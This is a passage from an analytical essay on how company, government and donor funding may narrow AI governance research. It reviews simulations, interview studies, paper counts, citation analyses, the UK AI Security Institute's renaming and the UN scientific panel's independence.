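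The companies' money made Morganroth more productive and prominent than colleagues with other views. It did not corrupt his judgement, because he had held the same views before they paid him.

As an invented example, suppose that heavy chatbot use makes some people lonelier, and that 100 research groups study the question. Half follow users for a year and detect the harm in 80% of their studies. The other half run two-week trials and detect it in 20%. Each group runs two studies a year and publishes every result.

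1. At the start, each half produces 100 studies. The year-long groups report harm in 80 and the two-week groups in 20, so 100 of the 200 studies (50%) report harm.
2. A company now pays the two-week groups to double their output. They produce 200 studies, of which 40 report harm. The total is 120 out of 300, or 40%.
3. Over time, groups close and new ones replace them. New groups learn their methods from existing ones, and the more a group publishes, the more successors it trains. The two-week groups produce two-thirds of the studies, so they come to make up two-thirds of the groups. If the company keeps paying, the share reporting harm falls to 32%.

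The share keeps falling as long as the funding continues:

| Stage | Year-long studies | Two-week studies | Studies reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company's money | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Company doubles the output of two-week groups | 100 | 200 | 40% |
| After one round of replacement | 67 | 267 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 40 | 320 | 27% |

Each round doubles the number of two-week groups for every year-long group, so after n rounds the share reporting harm is

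0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 2^(n+1))

which approaches 20%, the rate for two-week trials alone. The effect also outlasts the money. If the company stops paying after the first round of replacement, all groups go back to two studies a year, but two-thirds of them now use the two-week method, and the share reporting harm is 40% instead of the original 50%.

Every study in the example passes the publication test, and researchers were asking the question before the company arrived. The two tests judge single projects, but industrial selection affects the mix of projects, so a field can be biased even if every researcher in it could truthfully say that nobody had influenced them. A reviewer could still detect the problem by sorting studies by method, because at every stage in the table the year-long studies find harm 80% of the time and the two-week studies 20%. A reviewer who only counted papers would conclude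 that the evidence of harm was getting weaker.

Holman and Bruner ran a more realistic version as a computer simulation. Twenty scientists choose between two treatments, one that works half the time and one that works 45% of the time. Each scientist tests whichever treatment looks better, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Each has a slight methodological bias that makes a treatment look better or worse than it is. A company funds extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the weaker treatment's success by more than a set margin, and newcomers tend to copy the most productive scientists.

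In these simulations, funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made it less likely still. Who paid the scientists could not affect their beliefs, so the bias did not come from conflicts of interest. If all the scientists used the same method, the company had no methods to choose between, and its money had no such effect. But varied methods led some communities to settle on the weaker treatment even without a company, so industry funding does not explain every mistaken consensus.

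Public money can make the problem worse. In the chatbot example, suppose a government agency pays for 100 more studies at the second stage and gives them all to the most productive groups. These are the two-week groups, because the company has doubled their output, so the share of studies reporting harm falls from 40% to 35%. If the agency instead ignores company-funded work when it compares the groups, they all look equally productive, so it divides the studies evenly and the share rises from 40% to 42.5%. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, selecting groups by total output also made the problem worse, while ignoring company-funded work reduced it.

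In the simulation, the company knows each scientist's bias exactly. A real company has to guess from published work, but it can correct a bad guess, as the drug companies did with Winkle.

A harder problem is that the example assumes heavy chatbot use is harmful and year-long studies are the better method. If heavy use were harmless and the year-long studies were picking up something else, the company's money would be moving the field towards the truth. A company that funds short trials may sincerely think they are more rigorous, and outsiders have to settle which method is better before they can call the result biased.

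AI governance has the features that Holman and Bruner consider sufficient for industrial selection: varied methods, rewards for productive researchers, and companies that can choose whom to support. Evaluators still disagree about how to measure what a model can do, and labs choose who receives their fellowships, grants and access. Researchers would need to measure whether selection has changed which AI topics people study.

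### What experts and news reports add

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, such as congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks, about how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Experts named agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and solutions people discuss, in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13 and control of information in nine. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policymakers, came up in 10.

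Several interviewees described something close to industrial selection. One said that companies support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs", instead of paying anyone to change their view. Another said that academics who need a company's computing power may end up doing research that is useful to the company instead of following their curiosity. A third had asked a small circle of critics of corporate influence, at a conference on the ethics of AI, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. This shows how common such ties are, but these people had remained critics.

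Companies can influence what gets researched even when they aren't paying for it. Some experts worried that voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's policy on how it would handle increasingly capable models, set the terms for later regulation. Once a law requires labs to publish such policies, as SB 53 does, practitioners will ask researchers how to improve them, and may not ask whether they are the right tool. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation is often beneficial, and they don't claim that these companies acted in bad faith.

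Interviews are a good way to learn about private dinners, friendships and unspoken expectations, which leave few public records, but not how often these things happen or how much they matter. Wei and colleagues showed their interviewees a list of possible mechanisms and asked which were most relevant, so the answers partly reflect what was on the list. They found some of the experts through their own contacts and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Academic capture came up in 10 of the 17 interviews, which shows that experts outside the companies often saw it as a problem, but not what share of research projects were captured.

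Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their main worry was that regulation would be weak or absent. Stigler's followers usually worry instead that established companies will seek strict rules to keep out competitors. People accuse AI companies of both. eWeek reports that the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Wei and colleagues caution that some accusers have commercial reasons to make such claims.

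In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted 27 mechanisms of influence into five categories, including direct influence on policy, evasion of the law, and influence on public debate and knowledge. Funding research and education is one of the 27. They read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most frequent categories were influence on public debate and knowledge, and evasion of the law. Companies and officials often justified their positions by saying that regulation stifles innovation or creates red tape.

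The total of 249 depends heavily on which articles the team chose. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a private forum where the researchers had been sharing stories about regulation and corporate influence. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the EU's final negotiations over its AI Act and three global AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and staff moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage, but even these are probably too high, because the team kept only articles whose titles contained certain words, including the names of large AI companies.

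Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, as researchers often do when material needs interpretation, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

The study's method also can't fully support the word "capture" in its title. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a lobbying meeting is capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public, and a news story about the meeting will seldom show that it did. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list of mechanisms is therefore more useful than their total, because investigators can use it to decide what to look for, including some things the interviewees hardly mentioned, such as public officials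 who own shares in the companies they oversee.

### Knowledge that only the labs have

Defenders of industry involvement can accept much of this evidence and still say that there is no good alternative, because labs know things about their models that nobody else knows. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, since companies give regulators technical expertise and information about what is happening inside the companies. A regulator who refused to hear from labs would have fewer biased sources, but would understand the technology less well and might write rules that do not work.

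The heart drug case also supports this reply. Many of the researchers who led the trial that exposed the danger had received industry money. They knew the drugs and patients well, and they reported the result even though it ended a treatment they had helped to promote. A rule excluding everyone with company ties would have kept them out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want complete separation either, because collaboration gives academics access to data and helps their findings reach products.

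But companies often inform and influence at the same time. One former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had fought cybercrime. They gave legislators useful information mixed with points that suited the company. Legislators who needed the hearing to learn about the subject would probably not have known enough to separate the two.

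Only Meta could have compared what different groups of teenagers saw, but the public learned about the difference through leaked documents. When only one company holds some evidence, that is a good reason to ask the company for it, but not a reason to let the company decide whether anyone else sees the conclusions.

The labs answer that some conclusions contain trade secrets, and at least some do. A report on how well a model's safeguards work might reveal how the model was built, which would help competitors. But RBC-Ukraine notes that what companies treat as commercially secret often overlaps with information about the risks. Without reading a redacted passage, outsiders can't tell whether the lab was protecting its technology or its reputation.

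## How much have industry ties narrowed what is studied?

Researchers can't detect industry's influence on which topics get studied by reading any single study, so they count what whole fields publish. These counts can show narrowing only by comparison, so some teams have compared company papers with university papers, some have compared papers with and without industry ties, and some have tracked topics over time. Their answers differ a good deal, partly because they made different comparisons.

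### Company papers and university papers

The count closest to AI governance is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly language models, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories.

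Companies increasingly concentrated their research on two of the eight topics, alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and testing and evaluation. Both mostly concern a model before its release. Research on ethics and bias came largely from universities, and companies published little on policy or on the effects of products already in use.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These appeared in 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%), after dividing the credit. Both percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including the many that have nothing to do with safety. (An appendix gives smaller totals for both groups, which would make the shares 5% and 7%.)

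If company researchers had covered these subjects at the same rate as university researchers, they would have published about 93 papers on them instead of 67, a difference of 26 papers across five companies over more than five years. University researchers, whose employers do not sell models, also left these subjects out of 94% of their papers. Company incentives therefore cannot fully explain the neglect, and by this measure they explain only a small part of it.

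The totals hide larger differences between subjects. The rates here come from dividing the paper's counts by each group's total:

| Subject of the keywords | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
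| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the university rate, which makes commercial sense because customers complain when a model invents facts. Without the accuracy papers, the company share falls to about 3% and the university share to about 5%. Companies wrote about misinformation at roughly a third of the university rate. The two groups wrote about persuasion and addiction at almost the same rate, although these are topics where a company might have most to hide. The counts are so small that a few papers could reverse some of these comparisons.

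The results also depend heavily on the keywords. The medical list has "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about diagnosing patients. The list for persuasion and addiction includes "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in how its developers score it. This is often a training problem with no user involved. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots, but a paper about lonely users might not contain any of their keywords.

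The finding that companies concentrate on the period before release also depends on how papers were categorized. Strauss and colleagues gave each paper only one label and defined alignment as pre-release work. Several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of some chatbots to agree with their users, therefore counted as pre-release work, although people encounter sycophancy in finished products. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted such papers again in the keyword search. They also used two other language models to estimate the share of testing papers that dealt substantively with products in use. The estimates were between 15% and 35%, but both models left many papers unclassified, and one assigned most of these to the pre-release group only after further prompting.

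The language model's labels are another weak point. Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different parts of the paper, and they don't report having people check the labels. Labelling 100 of the abstracts by hand and comparing the results would have shown how often the model was wrong, and whether it made different mistakes with company papers. The 4% and 6% figures are unaffected because they came from the keywords alone.

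### Similar gaps for different reasons

Company influence could be large even if the difference between companies and universities is small, because the two groups could neglect the same subject for different reasons. A lab has little reason to publish an analysis of its users' records that might help someone sue it, while a university researcher who would gladly publish one cannot get the records. Strauss and colleagues stress this difference in access. If they are right, a company's decision about its data also affects the figure for universities.

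Data access explains some of the gaps better than others. Researchers need the company's logs, or an expensive substitute, to study how long teenagers spend with a chatbot and what it tells them, but they need only an account to test whether a model will write convincing false news. Universities wrote more about misinformation than about persuasion and addiction, as one would expect if access mattered, though the keyword lists make this weak evidence.

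The count by Strauss and colleagues may also miss research that companies never publish. Google DeepMind's output of public papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and one reported reason is that the company wanted to keep findings from competitors. The count leaves out system cards, the reports that labs issue with new models, some of which discuss persuasion.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a concern about existential risk that spread from philosophers to the labs and then to universities. They trace this history in a few paragraphs and do not test it against their data. In that data, safety and reliability made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%), so companies were not avoiding safety as a whole.

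The neglect seems to extend well beyond these 11 institutions. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health, such as deskilling and addiction, while more than 2,000 concerned AI safety. Most authors at these conferences are not lab employees, so the number could be this low only if many of them also neglected these threats.

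Topics also change because the technology does. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the share of safety papers trying to understand how models work fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same period, work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, and theoretical work on the foundations of AI agents fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 percentages are unstable, since they appear to come from only 34 papers, but the direction fits the arrival of chatbots that millions of people could try to misuse. Without company money, the field would probably still have moved somewhat in the same direction.

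Topics also differ by conference. In the same count, almost half of the ethics papers at two large machine learning conferences concerned privacy, while conferences devoted to fairness and ethics had more on governance, participation and accountability. Measuring narrowing only at the machine learning conferences would therefore overlook much of the work that critics say is missing.

### Hidden ties in social media research

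Counting papers by employer misses academics who take company money. Bak-Coleman and several of his earlier co-authors looked for these ties in research on social media, a related technology, so their results do not measure anything about AI governance. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, January 2026) covers 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers searched public records for funding, collaboration or employment linking each author to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the journal's period for declaring interests, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

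Of the articles studied, 49% had disclosable industry ties, but a reader could have identified a tie from only 20% of them. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. An article counted as tied if any of its authors had a tie, so the 21% of authors with ties accounted for about half the articles. The tenth of authors with the most company support accounted for 79% of the total, measured in years of funding or collaboration with each company.

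Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the articles by shared references to see whether industry ties were more common in some subjects than in others. This produced five clusters of 31 to 82 articles. Ties were about as common in the clusters on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis as in the whole collection. They were more common than expected in research on people sharing misinformation, and rare in research on platform dynamics, where the abstracts used more words about the structure and behaviour of networks.

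One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that puts responsibility on users. Data access doesn't explain it well, since a researcher can survey people about whether they would share a false headline without any platform data. But company preference doesn't explain why ties were no rarer in the mental health cluster, since research on whether platforms harm teenagers threatens the companies at least as much as research on networks does. Companies might instead influence how researchers frame mental health questions, which a comparison between clusters could not detect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say researchers need to look for bias within topics.

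Undetected ties could change the results in either direction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked their method against the CVs of journal editors and found that public data revealed only 14% of the years in which the editors had company funding, so they reasonably treat 49% as a minimum. The comparison between clusters is less secure, because missing ties would distort it if researchers in one subject were better at acknowledging their funders than those in another. Outsiders cannot check this without repeating the work, because the team does not publish its data, which would identify individuals.

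The articles' editors had ties as well. Among 80 academic editors, 34% had at least one, and tied editors handled 35% of the articles that had an academic editor. Adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that about 80% of the articles had a tied author, editor or reviewer. That figure relies on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named, and it treats a reviewer's old grant from Google as a tie even when the article is about X. It shows how hard it would be to find an uninvolved expert in this field, but not that the companies influenced 80% of the articles. (Even the critics have connections, as they disclose. One of them was listed on a Meta grant without receiving money from it, and Microsoft has funded a research centre to which two of them belong.)

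### How far the comparison carries to AI

Meta, Google and Microsoft, three of the four companies in the social media study, also develop AI models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues covered social media and AI together in their 2025 paper because these companies control the data in both fields.

Undisclosed ties also occur in writing on AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article that called for more evidence before governments pass strict AI rules. Five of that article's 17 authors held company positions that it did not disclose. They included a vice president of AI research at Meta and founders of several AI companies. But critics picked out this article because of the omission, so it cannot show how common undisclosed ties are.

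The closest systematic count for AI is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which searched *Nature* and *Science* for position papers on AI's ethical and social effects. Of the 17 it found, 10 (59%) had an author with past or present financial ties to a large technology company. This is close to the 49% for social media, but the count included awards and consulting jobs of any age, and with so few papers, each one changes the result by about six percentage points. Later writers have overstated the finding's scope. For example, a December 2025 study of conference papers cites it as a finding about papers in "top AI journals", which suggests a much larger collection.

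Other differences make the social media percentages a poor estimate for AI governance. Much of the field's work appears in reports and posts without competing-interest statements, and institutes such as GovAI rely largely on philanthropic money. The most common tie in the social media study was past collaboration with company staff, which may be rarer in AI. Magnur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found that academics and industry researchers wrote AI preprints together less often than they would if everyone chose co-authors at random. This is weak evidence that these ties are rarer in AI, because people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution, and companies can fund much of a field's work even when joint authorship is well below the random rate.

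Employment may matter more in AI governance than it did in social media research, where it was the least common kind of industry tie. People move readily between governance institutes and labs, and someone who hopes to join a lab next year has no tie to declare yet. But AI researchers can test released models themselves, and can download some and examine them without permission, whereas outsiders could never run Facebook's ranking algorithm on their own computers. The comparison with social media research is therefore most useful for questions about how people use AI products, and least useful for questions about what a model can do.

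### Who gets the attention

A company could narrow a field without reducing the number of papers on any subject if the work it supported drew most of the readers. In the social media study, articles with industry ties received roughly twice the attention of others, counting citations, policy documents, news stories and social media posts. Strauss and colleagues found a wider gap, with company papers averaging 78 citations and university papers 22. Companies wrote 30% of the papers in that comparison and received 60% of the citations.

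Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied funding instead of employment. They used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from 10 leading AI conferences to identify funders. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Their main analysis covers 2018 to 2022, so it ends just as ChatGPT appeared. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, which is broader than the "Big Tech" in the title.

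The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. This is solid evidence that company-funded papers get more attention. The paper's claim that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with other funding, is much less reliable. Each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. As a group grows, its h-index normally grows more slowly than its number of papers, because each increase requires more papers with more citations each. The group with other funding was five times as large, so its percentage would have been lower even if its papers were equally good.

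Funding type also explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and interpret it as 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

Their evidence on insularity and recency bears more directly on narrowing, but the effects are small. The share of citations that company-funded papers gave to other company-funded papers was only two percentage points above the average for all three groups. Papers with other funding and papers with none favoured their own group by more. The works that company-funded papers cited were on average 4.79 years old, about three months newer than those cited by unfunded papers (5.03 years).

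Gnewuch and Ruas also report that company-funded papers drew on a narrower range of academic fields, with 77% of their citations going to 10 fields, compared with 72% for unfunded papers. But those 10 fields appear to be the ones company-funded papers cited most, a choice that would usually make those papers look more concentrated. It would be fairer to compare the share of citations each group gave to its own top 10 fields.

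The attention gap survives these objections, since three studies found it using different methods. The results of all three are consistent with innocent explanations. Companies hire well-known researchers and release popular tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, that others then have to cite. A difference in topics does not explain the gap, because Strauss and colleagues found in one regression that company papers were still more likely to be among the top 1% most cited after controlling for subject.

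### How academics adapt

Interviews can help show why a researcher chose a topic, which citation data cannot. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2024), Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics between May 2022 and March 2023. The academics were in six university research networks with "AI" in their branding, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia.

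Some interviewees had adjusted their research agendas to suit industry. One humanities or social science academic said that, if free to follow their intellectual interests, "I'd look more like a traditional humanities scholar". They wanted a career that the university would recognise and an agenda that could attract funding. Others described the goal of their work as "scale", meaning algorithms or datasets usable in many settings. Berman and colleagues compare this to how technology companies make money. A researcher with that goal has less reason to spend three years studying how one hospital uses one system.

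Academics had reasons to work with industry without companies asking them to. Berman and colleagues found that national funders and universities rewarded industry partnerships, and that short-term jobs made academics keen to stay employable in both academia and industry. Berman and colleagues also found academics using industry's interest for their own ends. Some interviewees worried less about industry's influence than about industry losing interest in them.

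Several participants had changed how they described their work more than the work itself. They argued for broader definitions of AI, or made a project look closer to what industry wanted. Anyone who counts papers by title and abstract, as Strauss and colleagues did, will therefore count a philosopher who relabels an old project "AI ethics" as having changed subject. They can also miss a real change, if a researcher keeps the old label but drops questions that a partner might dislike.

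Berman and colleagues recruited people who had joined AI networks, partly through introductions from other participants. These networks exist to broker partnerships, so academics who avoid industry were probably under-represented. The published account does not report how many of the 90 participants had changed their research agendas. The study is good evidence that academics sometimes redirect their research, but it does not show how often they do so.

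### What would establish cause

None of these studies shows that industry ties caused anyone to study a subject less. Strauss and colleagues compared institutions that differ in many ways besides whether they have a product to sell. Gnewuch and Ruas could not tell whether money changed the papers or went to papers that were already different. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether ties shift researchers' priorities or companies support people whose priorities already suit the companies. They also don't know whether ties make scientists prominent or go to scientists who already are.

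These possibilities call for different responses. If company money changes what researchers choose to study, one might advise them to turn it down. If companies pick people who already study convenient subjects, turning the money down won't change what those people study, and it would be better to fund the people the companies pass over. If researchers with and without industry ties are both following the technology, neither response will help.

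One way to separate them is to follow the same researchers over time. Suppose U₀ is the share of papers on an unwelcome subject, such as harms from released products, among researchers who never form ties, and U₁ is their share some years later. T₀ and T₁ are the shares for researchers who form ties in between. The gap at the end is

U₁ − T₁ = (U₀ − T₀) + [(T₀ − T₁) − (U₀ − U₁)]

Part of the gap between tied and untied researchers existed before anyone had a tie, and this part reflects selection. The rest is how much further the tied researchers moved away from the subject, which is the estimate of redirection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that work on the subject falls from 30% to 25% among untied researchers and from 20% to 10% among tied ones. The final gap is 15 points, of which 10 come from selection and 5 from redirection. The 5-point fall among untied researchers is a change in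 the whole field, but looking only at tied researchers would make the companies seem responsible for it.

The data for such a study mostly exists. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) used publication records to follow AI researchers as they moved from universities into industry. Finding the ties is harder, because few of the editors' funding years showed up in public data. The method also assumes that both groups' research would have changed in parallel without the ties. That assumption fails if people seek company money because they have already decided to change subject.

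A lottery would remove this problem. A lab could choose winners at random from the qualified applicants for a fellowship or grant, then let outsiders compare what winners and losers published over the next five years. The outsiders would classify the papers without knowing who had won. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average in ability, ambition and previous interests, so a lasting difference would be the effect of the award.

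Such a trial is feasible at the size of existing programmes. If 30% of the losers went on to publish on harms from released products, and the award cut this to 20%, the trial would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. With 200 winners, about 450 losers would be enough, and Anthropic's technical safety fellowship has already taken more than 200 people. To measure selection as well, the outsiders would need the lab's usual ranking of the applicants, to see whether it favoured people who had avoided awkward subjects before applying.

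Even this would miss some of what Berman's interviewees described. Academics who drop a subject in the hope of winning company money do so before applying, whether or not they then win the lottery. Detecting that would require comparing applicants with similar researchers who never applied, and asking both groups early on what they would study if nobody were paying.

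## Can governments and philanthropic funders narrow research too?

Researchers who turn down company money usually depend on a government or a charitable donor instead. Ministers have policies to deliver, and donors have beliefs about which problems matter most. Either can leave a subject unstudied without interfering with anyone's results, so the question test and the publication test apply to them as much as to labs.

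### A change of name at the UK institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute planned its tests around three areas of risk: misuse, effects on society, and AI systems acting autonomously. We Count's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations* describes the institute's early case studies on misuse and on bias.

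On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and promised closer work with defence scientists and the national security agencies. He also said that the institute's work "won't change".

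Some of it did change, though less than the new name suggests:

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Named at the launch, with a case study | Excluded, and left to other parts of the department |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned at the launch | Excluded |
| Crime and security | Already in the remit | Expanded, with a new team |
| Loss of control over AI | Named at the launch | Kept |
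| Misinformation | Named at the launch | Kept in part, through work on persuasion and trust in information |
| Overreliance on AI, jobs and markets | Covered by "societal impacts" in general | A new programme for 2025 |

Bias is the only subject that AISI clearly dropped when it shifted its focus to "security". The research agenda it published three months later has no programme on bias, but it still covers other social questions, including people who form one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, a subject that AI conferences have mostly ignored. A 2026 AISI job notice also lists psychological wellbeing among the things its Societal Impacts team studies.

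Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. He did not say whether those programmes could test a model before its release, as the institute can. Universities already do most of the research on bias, by Strauss and colleagues' count, but they seldom see unreleased models. The change therefore probably reduced bias researchers' access to models more than it reduced their number.

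Critics objected within hours. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focused on the defence partnership and treated it as a turn towards military and security uses of AI.

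Ministers had their own interests in the decision. The same announcement revealed an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its model Claude could help public services, so the government might become a customer of a company whose models its institute tests. Governments also run automated systems that can wrong people, as Australia did with Robodebt, and research on unfair decisions can embarrass them. Neither the announcement nor Kyle's letter shows that these interests influenced the decision.

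Kyle, though, dropped the subject in public and had to defend the decision to Parliament, whereas a company can stop studying something without telling anyone. This difference is smaller for the research AISI keeps secret, since outsiders can't object to losing a project they never knew about.

### The UN panel and its independence

No single minister can change the remit of an international body. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI.

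A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked what protected the panel from states and industry. They compared it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists write long assessments while governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They consider this line-by-line approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem, and they could not tell whether states filter the AI panel's reports in a similar way.

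The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had already given a partial answer, stating in its report that it "exercised full discretion" over what to include. The United Nations' *FAQ* adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". These are assurances, but the critics were asking for procedures, which the panel has had to create itself.

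Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel and more say over which experts joined it. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its rules and left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write them.

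Line-by-line approval also has advantages that the AI panel gives up. IPCC scientists can veto any edit that departs from the scientific consensus, as Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a proposal for the largest AI conference to help researchers reach agreement. Once governments have endorsed a summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations. They will also find it awkward to dispute the science later because they negotiated every line.

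But the IPCC's process is slow. An assessment takes six or seven years, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. At that pace, the AI panel's first report would appear in 2032 at the earliest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a quicker process, in which an advisory council could change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. Unless the scientists also had a veto, such a council would have had more power over the text than governments have over the IPCC's summaries.

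States can still try to influence the panel through its membership and its choice of subjects. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, and that China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The panel is free to ignore a request like China's, and because China made its request publicly, readers can check whether the panel ignored it.

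On industry, Tucker and colleagues mainly criticise the panel's disclosure. The panel names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. It does not give amounts or conditions, and it does not publish its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is "not evidence of capture". They also declare an interest, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Panel members must disclose conflicts to the UN, but readers cannot check those disclosures. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them, so it is no more open on this point than the AI panel.

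Such a committee would have possible conflicts of interest to review. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after the British outlet investigated the panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This strengthens the case for publishing each member's interests, but it doesn't show that a donor changed a finding.

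Tucker and colleagues' complaint about priorities is harder to judge. They think the report puts advanced AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. The imbalance is hard to see in the chapter lengths. The chapters on human rights, information, democracy, culture and child safety fill about five pages, and the one on security, systems and the environment fills about three. But the panel doesn't explain how it chose what it calls "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, so readers can't tell whether a different 40 people would have chosen the same ones.

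Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, has also faced the opposite complaint. He leads a separate review, the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 governments support. When he announced an update to it in October 2025, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy called the absence of superintelligence and existential risk "disheartening", as the head of CeSIA recounts in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The way such reports work may partly explain the omission. Maria Ressa, the UN panel's other co-chair, told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This kind of rule excludes weak claims, but it can also exclude serious ones on which experts still disagree.

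### How much evidence a rule should need

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which officials need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. A government that demands evidence before regulating also influences what researchers study, because it decides which findings will count.

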